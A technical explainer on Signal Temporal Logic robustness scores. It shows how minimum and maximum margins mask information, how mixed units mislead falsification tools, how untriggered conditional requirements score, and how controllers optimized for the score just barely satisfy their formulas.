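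When a conjunction is satisfied, its score is also the margin of its weakest part. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, compare a behaviour that satisfies every part with a margin of 1 to one that satisfies a single part with a margin of 1 and the others with a margin of 10. Both score 1, although the first has several weak points and the second only one, assuming the parts use comparable units.

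The calculation with independent errors also applies to conjunctions, probably more often than to successive instants. Errors at successive instants tend to come from the same sensor and resemble each other, but the parts of a conjunction may describe quantities measured by separate sensors, such as the positions of several robots. In that case, five parts with narrow margins give five separate chances to fail.

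The score for an "or" is the margin of the best option, so it doesn't show whether another option is also satisfied. In an example by Mehdipour and colleagues, a signal with margins of 1 and 1 on two options scores the same as a signal with margins of 1 and 0.2. The score would be the same even if the second margin were −50. Suppose a robot must always stay in range of at least one of two wifi routers. A robot 10 metres inside the range of both scores 10, and so does a robot 10 metres inside the range of one and far outside the range of the other. If one router breaks down, only the second robot could lose its connection.

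"If φ then ψ" is also an "or", so a signal can score well because φ never happened, without any test of ψ.

### Behaviours with identical scores

The last column lists the margins by instant for temporal operators and by part for "and" and "or". Both behaviours in each pair have the score in brackets.

| Operator | What determines the score | What the score leaves out | A pair with the same score |
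|---|---|---|---|
| always, satisfied | the smallest margin in the window | how often the margin is that small | 3, 30, 30, 30 and 3, 3, 3, 3 (3) |
| always, violated | the worst violation | how long the violation lasts, and whether there are others | −2, 5, 5, 5 and −2, −2, −2, −2 (−2) |
| eventually: duration | the largest margin in the window | how long the success lasts | 2, −3, −3, −3 and 2, 2, 2, 2 (2) |
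| eventually: timing | the largest margin in the window | how close the success is to the deadline | 2, −3, −3, −3 and −3, −3, −3, 2 (2) |
| always eventually, within 5 s | the best value in the worst window | the gaps between successes | a margin of 2 every 2 s and every 6 s, −3 otherwise (2) |
| φ until ψ | the best candidate moment for ψ | how long ψ takes to come true | φ at 5 throughout, with ψ reaching 2 only at the first or only at the last permitted moment (2) |
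| and | the weakest part | how strong the other parts are | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 (1) |
| or | the strongest part | whether another part also holds | 1, 1 and 1, −50 (1) |

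## How do mixed units mislead a search for failures?

The score of an "and" is the smallest margin among its parts. When the parts use different units, the choice of units affects which margin is smallest. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must be above 5, and whose battery level, on a scale from 0 to 100, must be above 30. At position 6, the position margin is 1. The battery margin is at least 1 at any level from 31 to 100, so the score is 1 across that whole range, although a robot at 31 is about to break the requirement and a robot at 100 has a full battery.

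Soundness still holds with mixed units, because changing units never changes the sign of a margin. The perturbation guarantee also holds, since the robot still meets the requirement if its position and battery level each change by less than 1. But a change of 1 is a tenth of the position scale and only a hundredth of the battery scale.

Mehdipour and colleagues recommend normalizing the quantities, which here means dividing each margin by the length of its scale. The position margin becomes 0.1, and the battery margin becomes 0.01 at a level of 31 and 0.5 at a level of 80. The robot with the low battery now scores 0.01, so its weakness is visible in the score. But every battery level from 40 to 100 still scores 0.1, because the minimum ignores the larger margin whatever the units.

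A falsifier chooses its next input by comparing scores, so unsuitable units can keep it from finding a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues named this the *scale problem* in their 2019 paper on bandits. They note that expressing an engine's speed in revolutions per hour instead of per minute multiplies its margin by 60, although the car hasn't changed.

### The same car with larger numbers

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on the simulated car with automatic transmission. Under one of their requirements, AT5, the car must keep its speed below a limit and its engine speed below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds. They made eight versions, with speed limits from 130 to 137. Versions with higher limits are harder to falsify.

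For the harder versions, they also multiplied the model's speed output and the speed limit by the same factor: 0.01, 10 or 1,000. This changes nothing physical, so the same throttle and brake settings violate the requirement at every factor. They ran Breach, an established falsification tool, 30 times at each factor with different random seeds. Its optimizer was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries a group of inputs, keeps the best ones and draws the next group from around them.

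The table shows the results for version 5, whose speed limit is 134. The third column is calculated for a run in which the engine comes within 30 rpm of its limit. It shows how close the car must come to its speed limit, in the original units, before speed determines the score.

| Speed multiplied by | Speed limit | Speed determines the score once the car is within | Successes of Breach (of 30) | Successes of the bandit method (of 30) |
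|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 3,000 of its limit, so always | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 134 | 30 of its limit | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,340 | 3 of its limit | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 134,000 | 0.03 of its limit | 0 | 27 |

An engine margin of 30 is realistic. One requirement in the yearly falsification contest is that this car's engine stay below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds. Random inputs violate this requirement after about eight simulations on average.

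At a factor of 0.01, the speed margin is never more than 1.34, so it is almost always the smaller of the two margins. Breach was in effect searching only for a speed violation, and it needed 71 seconds on average. At the original scale, the engine margin determines the score of many runs until the car's speed exceeds about 104. Breach succeeded in only half its trials at this scale, and its average time rose to 369 seconds.

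At a factor of 10, speed doesn't affect the score of such a run until the car exceeds 131. Until then, an optimizer can lower the score only by bringing the engine closer to 4,780 rpm. Zhang and colleagues observed this with Breach in version 6, and they report that no input can push the engine past that limit. Breach was therefore searching for a violation of the one part of the requirement that this car always meets. It could have found a speed violation only by accident, and it found none in version 5.

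### Why a common size did not help

The obvious remedy is to bring the two quantities to about the same size. Engine speed has limits in the thousands and car speed in the hundreds, so one would multiply the car's speed by 10, and Zhang and colleagues treat their factor of 10 as a test of this idea. Over the five versions that they ran at both scales, Breach averaged 11.2 successes out of 30 at the original scale and 0.4 after rescaling. (Zhang and colleagues compare the 0.4 with 14.1, but that average includes three easier speed limits that they ran only at the original scale.)

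Dividing each margin by the range of its signal, as in the robot example, would probably have done no better. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) gives rough ranges for this car of 0 to 5,000 for engine speed and 0 to 100 for car speed. Dividing by these ranges makes the car-speed margin 50 times larger relative to the engine-speed margin. Breach never succeeded in version 5 when this factor was 10 or 1,000, and 50 lies between them.

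Breach did best at a factor of 0.01, where the two limits differ most in size, because the limit the car could break had the smaller numbers. If the car could exceed the engine limit but not the speed limit, the same factor would hide the failure. To choose a good factor, an engineer would need to know in advance which limit the system can break, but the search is supposed to find that out.

Normalization still serves its original purpose of making the score a better description of a single robot state, because a given number then stands for the same fraction of each scale. But a falsifier has to find a margin it can push below zero, and a margin's current size is only a rough guide to whether that is possible.

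Other fixed formulas have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues note that combining the parts by addition and multiplication, instead of maximum and minimum, doesn't solve the scale problem either. If a car's speed margin and engine margin are added, for example, a typical change in the engine margin affects the sum more than a typical change in the speed margin.

### Searching for one violation at a time

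Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. A run breaks the requirement "always φ₁ and φ₂" if φ₁ or φ₂ fails at any instant. A falsifier can therefore search separately for violations of "always φ₁" and "always φ₂", and stop when either search succeeds. The difficulty is dividing the simulation time between the two searches.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine as often as possible, but can only find out which one it is by also trying the others. In the bandit method the two parts of the requirement are the machines, and playing one means spending an attempt on violating it. Each attempt is one round of the usual falsification loop, adapted to the chosen part:

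1. A bandit algorithm chooses φ₁ or φ₂, based on the progress made on each part and the number of attempts spent on it.
2. The optimizer proposes an input. It uses only the earlier attempts on the chosen part and ignores the rest.
3. The monitor computes the robustness of "always φ₁" or "always φ₂" alone. A negative score ends the search, because the input is then a counterexample to the whole requirement.

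The list simplifies the optimizer's search. In the actual program, the optimizer keeps about ten candidate inputs and moves each three times before choosing one, so an attempt takes many simulations.

To compare the parts, the bandit algorithm needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on units. Zhang and colleagues call theirs the *hill-climbing gain*. For a part that the method has already tried, it is

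gain = (highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far,

and for an untried part it is 0. Since the optimizer works downwards, the highest score is normally the first one. If the speed margin has fallen from 40 to 10, the gain is 30/40, or 0.75. With the speed multiplied by 10, the margin falls from 400 to 100 and the gain is still 0.75.

A high gain doesn't mean that a violation is near. The engine margin could fall from 1,000 to 30, for a gain of 0.97, and then get no further. The method therefore can't always pick the part with the highest gain. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard bandit algorithms. One of them, ε-greedy, picks the leading part most of the time and a random one otherwise. The other, UCB1, adds a bonus for parts with few attempts. At attempt k, it picks the part with the largest value of

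reward + c · √(2 ln(k − 1) / N),

where the reward comes from the gain, N is the number of attempts on that part so far and c is a constant chosen in advance.

Suppose c is 0.5 and the method has made 20 attempts, 15 on the engine with a reward of 0.97 and 5 on the speed with a reward of 0.75. The bonus is 0.32 for the engine and 0.55 for the speed, so the totals are about 1.29 and 1.30. The next attempt therefore goes to the speed, although the engine has the higher reward. Without the bonus, the method could stay with the engine limit for as long as Breach did.

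In the table, the bandit method with UCB1 succeeded in at least 27 of 30 trials at every factor. It did better than Breach at the original scale, but there was almost no difference at a factor of 0.01, where Breach's search already focused on the right part. Over all eight versions of AT5, the bandit method averaged 28.2 successes to Breach's 14.1, and took 99 seconds to Breach's 366.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with Breach, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the bandit algorithm and how much from separating the two parts of the requirement. An engineer could also search for a violation of each part separately, giving each half the time. When Breach was in effect searching for a speed violation alone, it took 71 seconds on average in version 5 and always succeeded. Unsuccessful trials ended after 600 seconds, so half that time would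 usually have been enough. The bandit algorithm should matter more when violations are harder to find. Separating the parts is also simplest when they are joined by "and". If they are joined by "or", both must fail at the same instant, which takes a more elaborate version of the algorithm.

### When several requirements must hold at once

Sato and colleagues study the reverse task of finding an input that satisfies several requirements together. A falsifier can do this by searching for an input that violates the negation of the combined requirements. The main example is breaking in a new car. For 30 seconds the engine must stay at or below 2,400 rpm and the speed at or below 60, but the car must also reach third gear at some point. These requirements conflict because a car usually reaches third gear by going faster.

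The table shows three inputs from the paper. The optimizer now wants a high score.

| Input | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Standard score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full brake, no throttle | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| a third input | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

The input with the best standard score keeps the brake fully on and never uses the throttle. The car can't be more than two gears short of third, so this failure scores no lower than −2. The input with moderate throttle reaches third gear and exceeds the engine limit by only 9 rpm, under half a percent, but it scores −9. An optimizer that follows these scores therefore favors inputs that barely move the car.

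Sato and colleagues replace the scores with ranks. One requirement, here the engine limit, becomes the objective and the other two become constraints. Each input gets a rank for the objective, a rank for each constraint and a rank for how many constraints it violates. The input with the lowest sum of ranks is the best. All inputs that satisfy a constraint share first place for it. The moderate throttle ranks 2 for the engine, 1 for the speed, 1 for the gear and 1 for the number of violated constraints, for a sum of 5. Multiplying all the margins for a requirement by 10 or 1,000 doesn't change the ranks.

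With the engine limit at 2,400 rpm, ranking succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while Breach, using the same CMA-ES implementation, succeeded in 7. At 2,300 rpm, ranking succeeded in 9 and Breach in none. Breach's failed runs tended to end because the score had stopped improving, not because time had run out.

These figures are for the best choice of objective. With the gear requirement as the objective, ranking succeeded in 6 trials at 2,400 rpm and in none at 2,300, so it was no better than Breach. Sato and colleagues suggest choosing the requirement that the engineer expects to be hardest. Ranking removes the dependence on units, but the engineer still has to make a good guess about the system.

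### Which failure does the search find?

An engineer who wants to know how badly a system can fail may let the optimizer continue after it finds the first violation, which is a negative score. The optimizer then compares violations, and the effect of units reverses. While every part of a conjunction holds, quantities with small numerical values tend to determine the minimum. Once several parts fail, the minimum comes from the part with the largest overshoot, which is usually a quantity with large numerical values.

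In their paper on continuous-time signals, Mehdipour and colleagues show this with the same kind of car. The only input is the throttle, which ranges from 0 to 80 and changes every five seconds. For 30 seconds, the engine must stay at or below 4,000 rpm and the speed at or below 100. They minimized the standard score without normalizing it and obtained a run that breaks both limits, with the car speeding after second 20. Only the engine's worst instant affected the score, so making the speeding worse or prolonging either violation would not have lowered it.

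Mehdipour and colleagues then minimized an average-based score, which counts every violated instant of both quantities. In the resulting run, both quantities exceed their limits, and the violation is more severe, meaning that the total area above the limits is larger. They argue that engineers should deal with severe violations first, and that finding the worst behaviour is especially useful during design.

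The search was faster with the standard score, however. It found its first violation after 35 evaluations, compared with 56 for the average-based score, and reached the lowest score after 107, compared with 138. The gap in time to the first violation was smaller, at 23 seconds compared with 27. In this experiment, the standard score was better for a tester who only wants to know whether the car can break the requirement. It may be faster because one violated limit is enough for a counterexample, and using the minimum focuses the whole search on whichever limit seems closest to being violated.

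The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from averaging, because the average-based score was also normalized and the standard score was not. Normalizing alone might have made the optimizer respond to speed. With the rough ranges that Sato and colleagues give, an overshoot of 300 rpm becomes 0.06 and an overshoot of 15 in speed becomes 0.15, so speed would determine the minimum. The minimum would still reflect only one quantity at one instant. The measure of severity also favours the average-based score, which by definition rewards long violations of both limits. If the danger is a single extreme value, such as an engine speed that destroys the engine, the run with the worst peak is more serious, and the standard score is the better guide to it.

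The bandit method wouldn't find more severe failures either. It stops as soon as one part fails, and each of its two searches covers only one part. Its counterexample to AT5 shows a car going too fast, but not how the engine and speed parts might fail together.

### Falsification tools in 2025 and 2026

The yearly contest measures how quickly tools find a violation, and doesn't compare how severe the violations are. The organizers check that each submitted input breaks the requirement. Khandait and colleagues note in the 2026 report that tools typically stop at the first counterexample.

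The contest also provides little evidence about the scale problem for "and". *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the formulas, which the 2026 contest kept. The car with automatic transmission has a speed limit and an engine limit, but these are separate requirements, so no tool has to choose between them. When a benchmark joins several limits with "and", they usually concern the same kind of quantity, such as the four gaps between five cars. Some benchmarks mix units, for example engine speed with car speed, but only in conditional requirements.

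One contest tool, ForeSee, was built for the scale problem. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it computes margins for only a selected sequence of subformulas and checks whether the others are true or false. It chooses the sequence with a tree search over the formula, so it isn't limited to two parts as the 2019 bandit algorithms are. In the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, ForeSee was not the best contest tool on any of the 21 requirements. FReaK was best on 20, and ARIsTEO, which also searches a simplified model of the system, was best on the other. Because so few of these requirements mix units, the ranking is weak evidence about how well ForeSee handles the scale problem.

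Other tools add information that the standard score lacks. For the car's speed limit, ATheNA uses a hand-written measure that rewards a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking in the first 25. This measure has a weight of 0.6, and the automatic score has a weight of 0.4. Such a measure can steer the search towards a particular limit whatever the units, but someone has to work out beforehand how the system might fail. Ψ-TaLiRo considers all of a model's requirements together and uses the dependencies between them to search for violations.

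FReaK did not take part in 2026, and two new tools, CRLFal and GLLMPro, joined. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose inputs step by step, and rewards it with readings from a causation monitor instead of one score at the end. But the monitor still computes these readings from predicate margins, so the choice of units can affect the reward when a requirement combines several quantities.

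## What does the score say when a conditional requirement is never triggered?

In their 2019 paper on bandits, Zhang and colleagues give an example of a conditional requirement for a car: always, for 30 seconds, if engine speed exceeds 4,000 rpm, then speed exceeds 20. Written as an "or", this means that at every instant the engine speed is at most 4,000 rpm or the speed exceeds 20, so

score = minimum over time of max(4,000 − rpm, speed − 20).

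A parked car whose engine idles at 1,000 rpm for the whole half minute scores 3,000. A car at a steady 60 whose engine reaches 4,500 rpm scores 40, and at a steady 21 it would score 1. The idling car scores 75 times as high as the better of the other two runs, even though its engine never comes near 4,000 rpm and so only the other two test the requirement.

An engineer might notice that 3,000 is an odd score for a rule about speed, but an untriggered condition can also produce a score that looks ordinary. Suppose the engine of the car at a steady 60 peaks at 3,970 rpm. The condition never becomes true, yet this run also scores 40, because the speed margin of 40 is larger than the engine margin of 30 at the peak.

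Researchers who check programs and circuits with temporal logic call it *vacuous satisfaction* when a conditional requirement is never triggered. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a system that must acknowledge every request but never receives one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem and giving an efficient way to detect it. Checking for vacuity has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers, which examine every possible behaviour of a model.

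### Two ways to come close to a violation

According to Zhang and colleagues, most requirements in industry have this form, in which a countermeasure must follow a trigger. To violate one, a falsifier has to make the trigger true and the countermeasure fail at the same instant.

The standard score helps with the first step because the idling car scores highest, so a search for low scores moves away from idling and towards higher engine speeds. The difficulty comes later, as in this short drive.

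| Time (s) | Engine speed (rpm) | Speed | 4,000 − rpm | speed − 20 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | −20 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 12 | 800 | −8 | 800 |
| 2 | 3,900 | 18 | 100 | −2 | 100 |
| 3 | 4,300 | 26 | −300 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 34 | −500 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 38 | 1,200 | 18 | 1,200 |

The score of 6 comes from second 3, when the engine was above 4,000 rpm and the car was 6 above its minimum speed. But the drive also came close to a violation at second 2, when the car was still too slow and the engine was only 100 rpm short of the trigger. If a new input raises the engine speed at second 2 to 3,990 rpm, the larger margin falls from 100 to 10, but the score stays at 6. An optimizer therefore gets no signal from the score that the new input is closer to a violation at second 2.

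The scale problem makes this worse. In an "or", the part with the larger numbers tends to hide the other. The reverse happens in a satisfied "and". Engine margins can be in the thousands, so a slow car affects the score only when the engine is near or above 4,000 rpm.

### Scoring one part where the other fails

The bandit method of Zhang and colleagues searches for a violation of one part of a requirement at a time. An "or" is violated only when both parts are false at the same instant, so the two searches can't be independent. At each attempt, the algorithm still picks one part by its hill-climbing gain, but it computes that part's minimum margin only over the instants at which the other part is false.

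In the drive above, the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm at seconds 3 and 4, so an attempt on the speed part scores 6, the smaller of 6 and 14. The car is below 20 at seconds 0, 1 and 2, so an attempt on the engine part scores 100. If the engine reaches 3,990 rpm at second 2, that score drops to 10, which gives the optimizer a measure of progress that the standard score did not provide. A negative value on either part proves a violation, because both parts are then false at the same instant.

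The method assumes that each part is easy to make false on its own. The idling car's engine speed never exceeds 4,000 rpm, so there are no instants at which to score the speed part. The minimum of an empty set is plus infinity by the usual convention, so the speed part scores plus infinity whatever the car's speed. If most inputs produce this score, the scores give the optimizer no direction for its search.

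Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten families of requirements of this kind, each with several levels of difficulty. The bandit method with UCB1 succeeded more often on average than Breach in all ten. In one family, the car had to exceed a given speed whenever it was in third gear. Breach averaged 20.2 successes in 30 trials and took 223 seconds on average, while the bandit method averaged 29.2 successes and took 77 seconds. On the hardest version, multiplying speed by 10 reduced Breach's successes from 14 to 4, while the bandit method went from 28 to 29.

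The improvement was much smaller for a fuel controller that had to keep the air-to-fuel ratio near its reference value whenever it was in normal mode. Breach averaged 14.4 successes and the bandit method 16.4. On the hardest version, Breach had 6 successes and the bandit method 5. Such a large error in the ratio is probably hard to produce in any mode, so the assumption behind the method fails.

Some masking remains even when the assumption holds. Each attempt uses only the sign of one part, and the minimum still comes from a single instant. At second 4 of the drive, the car could slow from 34 to 27 without changing either score.

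### Adding margins instead of selecting one

*Valued Booleans* is a framework that stores a truth value and a non-negative robustness separately, so a tester can change how the robustness is computed without affecting the verdict. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, used it with additive connectives. If x and y are the robustness values of two parts, the rules are:

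| Parts | Additive "and" | Additive "or" |
|---|---|---|
| both true | 1/(1/x + 1/y) | x + y |
| both false | x + y | 1/(1/x + 1/y) |
| one true, one false | that of the false part | that of the true part |

The reciprocal formula is the same as the one for electrical resistors in parallel. It gives most weight to the smaller value but also responds to changes in the larger one. "Always" applies the additive "and" to all instants, after adjusting for the time between samples, so the result for a satisfied run is 1 divided by the sum of (time step / robustness).

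The last row of the table shows a weakness for conditional requirements. When the engine is above 4,000 rpm and the car is fast enough, exactly one part of the "or" is true, so the engine speed has no effect on the score at that instant. Likewise, the car's speed has no effect when the car is too slow but the requirement isn't triggered. In the example drive, one margin doesn't affect the score at every second except the last.

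The additive "always" partly offsets this because every instant contributes to the score. The drive's additive score is about 4.0. Raising the engine speed at second 2 to 3,990 rpm lowers it to about 2.9, so an optimizer can detect that near miss as well as the one at second 3.

The additive score still rewards never testing the requirement. The car that idles for 30 seconds scores 3,000/30, or 100, while a car that stays at 60 and 4,500 rpm for the same time scores 40/30, or about 1.3. Idling can also hide a near miss. If a car idles for 29 seconds and comes within 2 of a violation during the remaining second, it scores about 2.0, which is higher than the car that stays at 60. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues describe the same effect for "always" in general, where a long stretch with high margins can outweigh a lower minimum.

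They also define "if φ then ψ" with an extra factor k that multiplies the margin of the condition. This steers the optimizer toward triggering the condition before it searches for a violation of ψ. But it also makes the score more misleading for anyone who reads a high score as good behaviour. With k = 10, the idling car scores 1,000 instead of 100.

The additive connectives keep most of the laws of logic. The order and grouping of the parts don't matter, and "not (p and q)" still has the same score as "(not p) or (not q)". Two laws fail:

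- Idempotence, the law that "p and p" equals p. Writing a satisfied requirement twice halves its robustness, and writing a violated one twice doubles it.
- Distributivity, the law that "p and (q or r)" equals "(p and q) or (p and r)". The longer version contains p twice, which gives p more influence.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conjecture that no score can be idempotent, independent of order and grouping, and sensitive to every part.

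The standard score satisfies both laws, but it can differ between two formulas with the same meaning. One of their examples is a speed limit of 50 in third gear or lower and 200 in higher gears. An engineer can write this as two conditionals joined by "and", or as "third gear or lower and below 50, or a higher gear and below 200". At a speed of 30 in second gear, the first version scores 20 and the second scores 1, because the gear's margin of 1 limits the second score.

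In the experiments, each score guided 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues added a baseline that gives every satisfying run the same score, so its search is essentially random. One requirement was that the engine must stay below a speed limit whenever the car is in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50. With the limit at 3,000 rpm, every search found a violation with all three scores, and the random search was fastest. With the limit at 3,500 rpm, 19 searches found a violation with the additive score, and none did with the standard score or the random baseline. The standard score probably failed because the engine margin hid the much smaller throttle margin. The additive "or" counts both margins while both parts are true.

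A fuel controller had to keep the air-to-fuel ratio within a tolerance of its reference value from 1 to 5 seconds after any throttle change. With a tolerance of 16%, 20 searches succeeded using the standard score and 19 using the additive score, but the additive score needed an average of 546 simulations, compared with 319 for the standard score. At 17%, 7 searches succeeded using the standard score, 2 using the additive score and 3 using random search. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the best score depends on both the system and the requirement, which makes it hard to choose in advance.

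### Separating the test from the response

Both of these methods were designed to help a search. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, change what the score measures. An engineer declares which signals are inputs, which the environment controls, and which are outputs, for which the system is responsible. The usual minima and maxima then produce two numbers:

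- *Output robustness* holds the inputs fixed. Each input margin becomes plus or minus infinity, depending on its sign, and the output margins keep their values.
- *Input vacuity* allows the outputs to be anything. Each output margin becomes 0, and the input margins keep their values.

If the input vacuity is positive, the requirement holds regardless of the outputs, and the output robustness is plus infinity. If it is 0, the run tests the requirement, and the output robustness measures the response.

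The distinction also matters for violations. Ferrère and colleagues describe a system that must answer each request with a grant within 2 time units, where both signals count as present at 4 or more. The requests reach 5, but the grant signal never exceeds 1. The standard score is −1 because the requests are only 1 above the threshold, and lowering them below it would satisfy the requirement vacuously. The output robustness is −3 because the grant signal falls 3 short of the threshold.

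The car example shows a limit of this approach. Engine speed and vehicle speed are both outputs, since the driver controls only the throttle and brake. When both are declared as outputs, the idling car has an output robustness of 3,000, the same as its standard score, and an input vacuity of 0, as if it had tested the requirement. Ferrère and colleagues acknowledge that conditions often involve outputs, and say their measure then complements the older notion of vacuity, in which a run is vacuous if the condition never becomes true.

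An engineer can avoid this by treating engine speed as an input when computing the score. The table compares four runs in which both speeds stay constant for 30 seconds. The additive scores use k = 1.

| Run | Standard score | Additive score | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parked, 1,000 rpm | 3,000 | 100 | ∞ | 3,000 |
| speed 60, 3,970 rpm | 40 | 2.3 | ∞ | 30 |
| speed 60, 4,500 rpm | 40 | 1.3 | 40 | 0 |
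| speed 21, 4,500 rpm | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

The two runs that tie at 40 under the standard score now have different results, and infinite values mark the runs that didn't test the requirement. With this declaration, the output robustness equals the number the bandit method computes for the speed part, which is the lowest speed margin while the engine is above 4,000 rpm. The bandit method doesn't need inputs and outputs to be declared, but it uses this number only to guide a search.

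Ferrère and colleagues show the practical difference on a model of engine control. The controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 1% of 14.7 for 2 seconds whenever the driver suddenly moves the accelerator pedal by more than 10 degrees. In one run the pedal moved by only 9.95 degrees, which was too little to test the controller. The output robustness was infinite, and the input vacuity was 0.05, the number of degrees by which the movement fell short. The standard score was 0.08, which could be mistaken for a measure of how well the controller kept to its limit.

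They then searched for a violation, starting from a movement of 10.1 degrees, which does trigger the requirement. The search found the same violation with either score when the pedal angle was in degrees. When the angle was in revolutions, the condition's threshold became 0.028, and the standard score stayed at that value for all 100 simulations. That value came from moments when the pedal was at rest, so changing the size of the movement did not affect it. Output robustness excludes those moments, and the search using it found a violation after 88 simulations.

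Starting from an input that already triggers the condition avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is finding one. Output robustness is infinite for every input that doesn't trigger the condition, so it can't guide that search. Input vacuity could guide the search until the condition is triggered, and output robustness could guide it from there. Ferrère and colleagues describe an earlier method by Dokhanchi and colleagues that works in two such stages. It first looks for the beginning of an input that makes the condition true, then for a continuation that violates the response. Another method, by Akazaki, uses a statistical model to estimate which inputs are likely to make the condition true.

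In a second example, a controller for a hydrogen fuel cell, the requirement's condition is an on-off flag. The flag's margin dominated the standard score, which was 0.5 for satisfying runs and −0.5 for violations. Output robustness showed how the quality of the response varied with the controller's settings, but Ferrère and colleagues' search found no violation with either score.

Both numbers still mask how many times something happens. The output robustness is that of the worst response, so one poor response scores the same as ten equally poor ones. The input vacuity is 0 whether a run triggers the condition once or a hundred times.

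### Checking for vacuity separately

An engineer can detect the problem in a single run without a new score. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a vacuous run as one that never satisfies the requirement's condition. For the car, a monitor only needs to check a second formula, "always, engine speed at most 4,000". If that formula holds, the run didn't test the original requirement.

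A vacuous run can be harmless. Every drive without a crash, for example, vacuously satisfies a requirement about what an airbag does in a crash. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuity a model checker detects as a problem. For a test campaign, it is more useful to know whether any run triggered the condition than whether a particular run was vacuous.

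*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar check for a whole system. Its tool, MELA, learns a simplified model of the system and gives it to a model checker. If the model satisfies a conditional requirement, MELA also checks whether the model can reach a state where the condition is true, and reports vacuous satisfaction if it can't. The result is only as reliable as the learned model, which may lack states that the real system can reach.

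The LLM-Falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues still minimizes the standard score and has no separate measure of vacuity. But if its prompt includes an engine speed of 1,000 rpm at the critical instant, the language model can infer that the condition was false and that the next input should raise the engine speed.

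## What does a controller do when it is optimized for this score?

Controller synthesis can use the score as a constraint or as an objective. When the score is a constraint, the optimizer can stop improving it once the trajectory satisfies the formula and optimize for something else, such as saving fuel. When the score is the objective, the optimizer keeps raising it, but many trajectories may share the highest value, and some are much more fragile than others.

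### The cheapest plan that satisfies the formula

Suppose a quantity x starts at 0, and at each step a controller adds an input u to it, so x[k+1] = x[k] + u[k]. The controller must bring x to at least 5 by step 5 while minimizing effort, defined as the sum of the squared inputs.

To reach 5, the inputs must add up to 5, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The optimal inputs for reaching 5 in k steps are therefore 5/k each, and their squares add up to 25/k. This is 25 for one step, 6.25 for four and 5 for five. The plan with the smallest sum uses u = 1 at every step and reaches 5 only at the deadline. Its standard score is 0, the lowest that the constraint "score at least 0" allows.

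An engineer can ask for more by raising the threshold, for instance to a score of at least 0.5, or by writing a stronger formula, for instance that x must be at least 5 at three consecutive samples by step 5. The table shows the least-effort plan in each case. The score in the fourth column is always for the original requirement, and it equals the total shortfall in the inputs that the plan can tolerate. A late start of k steps means that every input comes k steps later than planned.

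| Constraint | Inputs | Cost | Score | Samples at 5 or more | Late start tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score at least 0 | 1, five times | 5 | 0 | 1 | none |
| score at least 0.5 | 1.1, five times | 6.05 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| three consecutive samples | 5/3, three times, then 0 | 25/3, or about 8.33 | 0 | 3 | 2 steps |
| three consecutive samples, with margin 0.5 | 11/6, three times, then 0 | about 10.08 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 steps |

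The higher threshold protects against weak inputs, but x still spends only one sample above 5, and starting one step late leaves it at 4.4. The longer stay protects against a late start but not against weak inputs. If the first input is 0.1 too small, x stays at 4.9 for all three samples unless the controller measures x and corrects it.

Raising the threshold far enough would also lengthen the stay above 5, as a side effect. The threshold must reach 1.25 before the plan that minimizes the objective has a second sample above 5, and 3.33 before it has a third. The objective value of that three-sample plan is about 13.9, compared with 8.33 for three samples under the stronger formula.

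In the constraint case, the formula and the threshold allow the first plan, which touches 5 at the deadline; the min-max definition is not the cause. Any score whose sign always matches the standard score's sign allows the same trajectories at a threshold of zero, however it combines the margins. An average-based score with this property would also accept the plan.

STL can already express the longer stay, as "eventually, always for two more steps, x at least 5". *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) uses a task that consists only of such stays. A simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) must start a three-sample stay in a target region during each of nine overlapping time windows.

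### Planned trajectories that just satisfy their formulas

Published planners behave the same way when they use the score as a constraint. In *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) plan a flight for a quadrotor that must fly below 5 metres per second until it reaches a charging station. The planner's objective only penalizes violations of the formula and the laws of motion, so a score above zero brings no benefit. In the resulting flight, the quadrotor meets the requirement when it crosses the station's boundary, then continues to its destination. Once it has crossed, it may fly at up to 10 metres per second.

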